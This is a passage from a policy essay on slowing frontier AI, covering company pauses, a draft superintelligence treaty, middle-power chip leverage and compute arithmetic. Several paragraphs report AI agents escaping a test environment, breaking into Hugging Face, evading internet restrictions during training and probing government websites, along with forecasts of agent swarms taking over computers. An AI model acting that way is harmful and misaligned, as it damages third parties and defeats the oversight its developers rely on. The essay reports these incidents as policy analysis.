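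Staff have had less success when a large customer opposed their demands. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that employees of both companies supported limits on military AI while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its own. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Google and OpenAI made agreements with the Pentagon anyway. Employees can also resign. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did so in September 2026, with a public warning about the race to superintelligence. But rivals may willingly hire someone else for the same work.

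Customers may push companies to go faster, since a startup that has built its product on Claude wants next year's Claude to be better. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' promises to slow down worried some of the startups that depend on them.

Investors put modest pressure on Textron over cluster munitions, and they could in principle put more on AI developers that rely on outside capital. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI might spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. But Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, so capital was not scarce. JPMorgan expects index funds to buy another $12.7 billion of Anthropic's shares if the company joins the Nasdaq 100, and those funds would buy regardless of their managers' views on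 superintelligence.

Insurers respond to expected claims more than to public disapproval. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities from business policies. Such exclusions could make a developer's customers more careful, but there is little evidence that insurers have slowed any developer.

Legislators can bind every company in their country at once, but they are slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that California's transparency law for advanced AI, SB 53, came in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. A campaign may also lose support if voters think it serves the industry. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to write rules that suited it. According to UA.News' *A six-week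 pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and privately, whereas the argument over AI is public.

### Why AI is harder to stigmatise than landmines

AI is harder to stigmatise than antipersonnel mines because hundreds of millions of people use it, while civilians have no use for mines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believes that and has a sick parent may think it shameful to slow AI down. Campaigners therefore need to stigmatise a particular kind of AI, or a reckless way of building it.

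There is no agreed test for whether an AI is superintelligent, so a company can honestly believe that its next model falls short of superintelligence. The treaty on mines has a clear test, which is whether a mine explodes when a person steps on it.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Pachocki proposed basing a threshold on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure is better. Perplexity also depends on how a company divides up the text. If a rival with an equally good model cuts the same text into twice as many pieces, its figure will be the square root of 8, or about 2.8. According to UA.News, Pachocki admits that the companies' figures are hard to compare.

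Companies could solve that problem by agreeing on a test text and a common unit. A harder problem is that OpenAI's published figures describe models after the first stage of training. Later training can make a model far more capable, and so can running many copies together.

Most of the harm from advanced AI is also still in the future. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet. A forecast persuades fewer people than the sight of injured farmers in a hospital. Still, the incident gave campaigners a real event to cite, which opponents of autonomous weapons have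 mostly lacked.

### What the companies have promised

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and influence to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing regardless of what the others do, though all might prefer to slow down together.

Under this competitive pressure, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was absent from the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the new condition removes the promise when it would matter most. However, pausing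 under the old promise might only have let competitors overtake Anthropic.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, developers in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

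The exchange resembles the rebels' signature in the model, because a company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy, but refusing after a rival had agreed would have looked bad. Both companies have since let evaluators in, but thezvi argues that neither has provided the full access it promised, partly because each wants to protect its intellectual property. Geneva Call would not let an armed group sign if it offered only partial access.

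On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and other press reports, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and nobody can enforce it in court. Because rivals signed together, none has to worry much about being the only one to admit an auditor. But the reported terms would not slow training.

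Amodei went further in his second essay, on 30 November, announcing that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research on making models more capable. He now wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

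OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours later but did not announce a matching delay. In terms of the model, the cost of a delay may exceed 2r, in which case a rival's example is not enough to make a company delay too. OpenAI had also paused some work in September, and could say it had already taken its turn at pausing.

### Whether the pauses followed pressure or incidents

| When | Company | What it stopped | Reason it gave |
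|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of July 2026 | OpenAI | Model training | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Anthropic | Main training of its next flagship model | To meet a higher safety standard first |

OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the first pause, according to Axios. OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in on 21 July, a week before the employees published their letter, so the incident probably encouraged both the letter and the pause. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites.

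Public attention may still have affected how OpenAI responded. A company can quietly fix a private failure and carry on, but Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. A pause that followed criticism without any incident would be better evidence that pressure works.

Anthropic's delay comes closer to showing that public pressure restrains companies. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that the delay did not result from a safety incident or from a credible concern that one had occurred. Yet his two reasons for slowing down in September had been the Hugging Face break-in and AI speeding up its own development. He had also signed the employees' letter, which made him part of the campaign, so it makes little sense to say that the campaign forced him to delay.

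Anthropic's delay also has a commercial explanation. Világgazdaság reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that only 27 percent of this went on serving paying users. Training fewer models would leave more money and computers for selling the existing ones. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) had made a similar point in September, suggesting that a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had new reasons to look responsible and profitable.

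OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their conduct and explained themselves in public. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Neither company gave up a model it had already built, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, which will make up for some of the lost time.

### The case that superintelligence could become taboo

Armies accepted the ban on blinding lasers partly because they did not yet depend on these weapons. Similarly, no company has yet claimed to have a superintelligence that a ban would force it to switch off. Developers would lose future profits, perhaps enormous ones, but people usually find it easier to forgo something than to give up something they already have.

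Some of the people who would build superintelligence already accept part of the argument for limiting it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control, and thinks every leading developer should be willing to say the same. Nuclear-armed states have never spoken of their arsenals this way. Legislators and OpenAI's own employees could quote the promise if the company later broke it.

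OpenAI's wording also leaves developers plenty of room to proceed. Its limits would rise as confidence in safety measures grew, and the developers would have the best information about when it had. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes companies can build AI safely and authoritarian states must not build it first.

The nuclear taboo covers using the weapons but not possessing them. A taboo on AI might likewise cover only a narrower act, such as letting an AI build its successor without human involvement or giving it control of a government. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that many people in the field have recently said they oppose handing the future over to AI. Companies would find such a taboo easier to accept than a ban on superintelligence, but also easier to evade, since they could keep one engineer in the room to approve whatever the AI proposed.

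### The case that stigma moves the work elsewhere

Pressure works best on developers with worried employees, a public reputation for safety and a democratic government. If they slow down, work may shift to companies that have none of these. Competitors kept releasing models in November. In *AI #196*, thezvi notes that OpenAI had released new versions of two models, Astra and Sol, and that reactions to Google's Gemini Neon were remarkably positive. The companies must have planned these releases before Amodei announced his delay, so the releases show only that competitors had not already slowed down.

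Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are essential to keep caution from becoming a "competitive disadvantage". OpenAI also complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Outside evaluators could reassure each company about the others if every serious competitor admitted them and gave them enough access.

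Chinese developers are the usual example of a competitor that American public opinion cannot reach. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they would gain less from an American slowdown than most people expect. It estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy in that time, and the gap might hardly change.

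Slowing the training itself would shrink the lead more, but still less than proportionally, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing as the one before. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, giving up half of it sets the company back six months, and its computing power then keeps growing at the same rate.

These estimates assume that Chinese companies remain followers. A long slowdown would give them more time to develop their own methods, and a six-week delay at one company is too short to test whether they would. Amodei says he will extend the delay if Anthropic's security is not good enough by January. An extension would hurt Anthropic more than the original six weeks, especially if OpenAI and Google have released more models by then.

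## What signatories could withhold from AI developers outside a treaty

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies in a few countries supply the processors, the memory and the machines used to make them. Members of an AI treaty could therefore withhold something outsiders need, which members of the landmine ban could not. As in earlier cases of trade denial, the result would depend on how much of the supply members control and how much they are willing to lose by withholding it.

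Proposals differ mainly on who would do the withholding. In one design, the United States and China stop first and press everyone else to comply. In the other, middle powers (states with influence but no leading AI developer) act without one or both of them.

### A ban led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the most detailed design of the first kind. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

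The draft limits the computation used in training because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It counts this computation in FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

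Developers passed the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP some time ago. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit.

To enforce these limits, each member would have to move every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so small unmonitored clusters could do little harm for now. Members would also ban research into better training methods and interview researchers to check compliance.

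An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions or block a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, including one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's data and expecting each to keep spying on the other. A member without a large intelligence service would have to trust the two countries.

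### How the draft treats outsiders

Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and would need permission to sell them even ordinary advanced chips. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in members' data centres, although Scher and colleagues say members could end this access too. A state would therefore have to join the treaty to own AI hardware without fear of a hostile response.

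This pressure would be strong if both leading powers joined the treaty. The draft estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, a developer elsewhere might take a couple of years to reach the same point.

If sanctions failed, members could take "Protective Actions" against an outsider, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Members promise not to treat such actions as aggression, but an outsider has made no such promise. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and many governments would deny that training an AI model is an armed attack. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes are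 good evidence that states will take such actions, but not that the actions are legal. A threat to take them would also be hard to believe if the outsider had nuclear weapons.

### Whether the two powers could want a ban

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. Critics of a moratorium argue that stopping would be against both countries' interests, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can be in a superpower's own interest.

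A simple example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the winner of a race to superintelligence gains 100, the loser loses 60, and each power has an even chance of winning. Let c be the chance that the AI escapes control, which would cost each of them 1,000. If both race, each can expect

20 × (1 − c) − 1,000 × c,

which is worse than the zero they get by both stopping once c exceeds about 2 percent. A power that races while its rival stops can expect

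100 × (1 − c) − 1,000 × c,

which stays positive until c reaches about 9 percent.

If c is between 2 and 9 percent, both sides would rather stop together than race, but each would gain by cheating, so the agreement needs inspectors and penalties. Above 9 percent, neither side wants to race if the other stops, but each may still race if it expects the other to, because it would lose by stopping alone and the danger would remain. Verification helps too, by showing each side that the other has stopped. A leader who puts c at 1 percent will prefer to race under any inspection system.

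### Who controls the inputs

The second design depends on what middle powers could withhold. The list in guywj's *The Future's Not Set* includes Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips require. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study by Dylan, a former policy official at the UK AI Security Institute, describes what ASML depends on. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego with lasers from the German company Trumpf. Another German company, Zeiss, is the only maker of the mirrors. ASML builds the machines under an American licence.

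According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. They are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

AI investment is heavily concentrated in the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private AI investment there reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, compared with a reported $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Five American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI.

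| Input | Main holder | Share | Foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | 100 percent | American light sources and patents, German mirrors and lasers |
| Advanced AI processors | Taiwan | About 90 percent | Dutch machines, American design software and customers |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, then the United States | Nearly all, from three firms | Dutch, Japanese and American equipment |
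| Data centres | United States, then China | About 75 and 15 percent of known AI supercomputing power in 2025 | Taiwanese processors, Korean memory |
| Private investment | United States | About 23 times China's reported total in 2025 | Some foreign shareholders |
| Customers | United States, European Union, Asia | No single holder | American and Chinese models |

The data-centre figures come from a 2025 survey by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, who could identify only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers. Sites are the easiest input to replace, since a developer that Norway turns away can build in Texas. A host country has more power over a data centre already on its territory, because it can cut the electricity or send inspectors. Capital is almost as easy to replace as sites, since other investors would buy any shares that Norway's wealth fund sold.

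### Whether owning a bottleneck gives a state leverage

ASML should be the best example of a middle power's leverage, since no other company can supply its most advanced machines. Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the 2022–2024 negotiations, in which the United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling some of its older deep ultraviolet machines to China.

At first the Dutch appeared to have some bargaining power with the United States. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' exports of chipmaking equipment to China, partly to win Dutch support. The two countries reached a deal in January 2023, but the Dutch didn't announce their controls until June, and they then licensed ASML to keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly delivered 21 machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November, and China's share of its sales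 rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

But the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of the licences early after American complaints. Washington could also have imposed the controls itself under its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". None of the American interviewees mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. They mostly cited the Biden administration's wish to keep its allies' goodwill, a wish that a later administration might not share.

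The interviewees may have played down any pressure they felt. The dispute was also about selling to a third country, and a Dutch government that feared extinction might take risks it would not take for ASML's Chinese revenue. Even so, a ban on exports to American chipmakers' suppliers would hurt the Netherlands first. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, and the US government could stop Cymer from shipping light sources.

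Withholding repairs would probably work faster than withholding new machines. TSMC would keep the EUV machines it has, but ASML's engineers work on site and have skills that customers cannot easily learn from a manual. As machines broke down, TSMC would make fewer chips, including chips that the coalition's own members need.

### What the controls on China achieved

The export controls on China are the closest thing to a trial of the second design with one of the two AI leaders taking part. The United States worked with the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to deny technology to China, the other leader.

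The controls have delayed China's chipmakers. They have been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019 and have had to make advanced chips with older machines that need more steps and waste more silicon. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet made working chips.

Chinese companies also found substitutes. The Dutch complained for years that American etching and deposition equipment, which carves and coats the silicon, was helping Chinese companies do without EUV. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which American officials had hoped the controls would prevent.

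Smugglers also brought AI chips into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived this way in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), written by a co-author of the draft treaty, points out that smuggled chips are a particular problem for a later treaty because they leave no sales records for inspectors to follow.

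The supplier with the most to sell wanted an exception to the export restrictions, as happened with nuclear exports to India. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for the US government receiving a quarter of the revenue.

Even so, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are only 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and nobody knows how much smaller the gap would be without the controls. A treaty meant to last decades would need denial to work much better than this.

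### A coalition of middle powers

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed that middle powers try to stop superintelligence without waiting for either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would jointly escalate from stricter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

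The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. This threshold protects the first members from acting alone, but it doesn't measure control over what AI developers need. The European Union and India together would just pass both tests without controlling Taiwanese processors or Korean memory. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would control far more of what developers need, but they would fail both tests, with only about 7 percent of world output and less than 3 percent of world population. The ozone treaty's threshold counted consumption of the restricted chemicals. An AI coalition could similarly require members that together supply, say, two-thirds of the world's advanced processors and memory.

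Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, says the proposal is honest about what such a strategy would take, but thinks no government would adopt it. It has "no off-ramps", and any member could gain a great deal by defecting. For example, Washington could offer South Korea secure access to American models and a trade deal the week after sanctions began. The coalition would then cost its remaining members more and achieve less. Supporters suggest heavy penalties for defectors, but imposing them would require an already damaged coalition to open a second economic conflict.

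Leicht also argues that pressure from abroad worked best when it drew little attention. Officials could once negotiate technical rules that foreign companies quietly accepted, but AI has become a matter of national strategy, and no American government wants to seem to take orders on it. He thinks that openly trying to constrain the United States through foreign law has made even modest international agreements harder to reach. He suggests that safety advocates instead help their own governments prepare for AI-assisted crime and economic disruption.

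Other proposals would use the same assets for different purposes. guywj describes a coalition, outlined by Judith Dada in the Economist, that would pool its bottlenecks to bargain for access to American models. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that similar countries share computing power and build competitive models themselves. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) would have them compete at adopting AI in government and business. A country that threatens to cut off ASML's machines to get the next American model cannot easily use the same threat to prevent anyone from building that model.

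In 2026, American policy cut allies off from Fable, a leading model from Anthropic, which reminded governments why they want access. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that Washington had not seriously considered the effect on allies. The cutoff could persuade a government to depend less on American AI, but it is at least as likely to persuade it to stay on good terms with Washington.

Canada's position is even weaker because it makes no advanced AI chips. In BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a policy adviser says that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser concludes that Canada needs partners with more leverage.

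### Retaliation and American protection

The states with the most useful inputs also depend heavily on the United States for their defence. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States, South Korea and Japan host tens of thousands of American troops, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. If Taiwan withheld inputs to stop an American company from training a model, it would risk losing American protection against China. Germany did not intervene when cluster shells left an American depot on its territory, although it would have risked much less by doing so.

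A coalition would also have to expect economic retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened higher tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. That autumn the Dutch government issued an order to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, and China responded by blocking exports of the company's chips from its Chinese factory. European carmakers warned of stoppages within weeks, and the Dutch suspended the order in November.

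Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but he calls using it "economically suicidal". He thinks they might use it anyway if AI left them desperate enough. The coalition's own supporters recognise that by then it might be too late. A superpower that believes superintelligence is a year away may accept any temporary loss to get there first. Middle powers would have the best chance if they acted early, but that is when their governments are least frightened and have the most to lose.

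### What Europe could demand in return for access to its market

The European Union can set conditions for selling a model to its 450 million people. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale.

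Few other middle powers have comparable rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required developers to evaluate their models.

It is unclear how far the European rules change what companies do elsewhere. In the literature that Schwab and colleagues review, some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more paperwork. Europe's data-protection law, by contrast, spread because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply and saw no point in keeping a second version. Others reply that the EU's code of practice for AI calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much. This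 reply is more convincing for safeguards that developers build in during training than for risk reports.

The EU has little power to stop training by withholding access to its market. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, of which 20 comes from Europe. It would accept European safety tests that cost it 5, but it would leave Europe if staying meant giving up a new model expected to earn another 100 elsewhere. Meta has already withheld one model from the EU over much less. A developer could also keep a powerful model inside the company and use it to build the next one, without selling anything in Europe.

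European buyers would have more influence if Japan, South Korea, India and Britain set the same conditions, because the developer would lose more by leaving. But if it did leave, those countries would also have to go without the model, and their companies would complain if American and Chinese competitors had it.

### How fast AI would improve without new hardware

Even if a coalition stopped the growth of an outsider's hardware, the outsider's models would still improve, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. "Effective compute" is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

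If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If a developer outside the treaty can't add training hardware, its effective compute still grows 3-fold a year. After two years it has grown 9-fold, instead of 225-fold.

The freeze slows progress less than those figures suggest. Progressing at 3 times a year, the outsider needs about two and a half years to make the 15-fold gain it would otherwise have made in one. The freeze therefore delays it by about 18 months for each year of normal progress.

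The growth rates of training compute and efficiency are both uncertain. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for leading models had grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. For efficiency, Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 a year, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth with new hardware | Growth with frozen hardware | Time to make one normal year's progress under the freeze |
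|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 3 times | 30 months |
| 10 times | 50 times | 10 times | 20 months |
| 60 times | 300 times | 60 times | 17 months |

If the highest estimate is right, a perfect hardware embargo would add only five months to each year of progress.

The example assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate with or without new chips. Without them, it would probably improve more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test ideas, and some ideas work only in very large models. Chips also wear out. If a fifth of the outsider's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, its effective compute would grow 2.4 times a year instead of 3.

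Other assumptions make the freeze look more effective than it would be. An outsider could move chips from serving customers to training, or run them for longer. A developer that uses a fifth of its chips for its largest training run could increase that run fivefold without buying more, which would offset a year of the embargo. If AI begins to automate research, efficiency could improve much faster. A country with its own chip industry, such as China, would not face a complete freeze.

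Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as hardware. But a coalition cannot interview researchers in a state that has not joined, and a new training method can spread through published papers.

### Chips that outsiders already own

Cutting off supplies does not affect chips already in use. At the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume for the 16-chip cluster, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's upper limit, in under three hours. Several American companies have more computing power than that. If the United States stayed out, a coalition would be denying new chips to the country that has most of the existing ones.

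Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. This makes the centres easy to find, but treaty members still cannot inspect one in a state that refuses. They would have to rely on satellite images, power use and informers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are doubtful about sites with about 1,000.

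Better methods will gradually make smaller sites dangerous. If efficiency triples every year, a result that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, which may be too few for inspectors to find. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to 5 chips after one year and below one chip after three.

A finished model is even harder to control. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, and the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. An outsider that stole or downloaded a dangerous model would not need the coalition's chips to train one. Even an outsider that agreed to delete a model could not prove that no copy remained.

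### How quickly members should be able to leave

A country far behind when the treaty begins could catch up while the leaders stand still. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses this danger to work out how much notice a member should give before leaving. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have limited the size of training runs, and that an outsider has just acquired enough chips for a run of the maximum allowed size and is starting to build a data centre.

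Members should be free to resume AI development in time to stay ahead of developers outside the treaty. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one company completed a leading facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements he compares it with.

The timing works only if members detect the construction as soon as it starts. If they learn of it two months late and then give notice, the outsider can train for two months before they are free to respond. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 12 months' notice, so even members that gave notice on the first day of construction would not be free to respond until eight months after the outsider's data centre was ready.

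But a short notice period makes it easier for a member to break away. The United States would keep its data centres during a pause, so it could begin a large training run the day its notice expired, leaving China only four months to prepare. China would so probably give notice the same week. Five countries left the mine ban within about two months of one another, and they had far less reason to fear being last.

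Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to hand over its large chip clusters or destroy them under supervision, so that it would leave without the means to race. A government might refuse to join on those terms, or might break the treaty openly instead of leaving, since nobody could easily force the United States or China to give up its chips. Finke warns that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom to change their minds.

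He would also impose the limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax them. A government could then promise its companies a date for reconsidering the limits, but the companies would have a strong incentive to stockpile chips before then.
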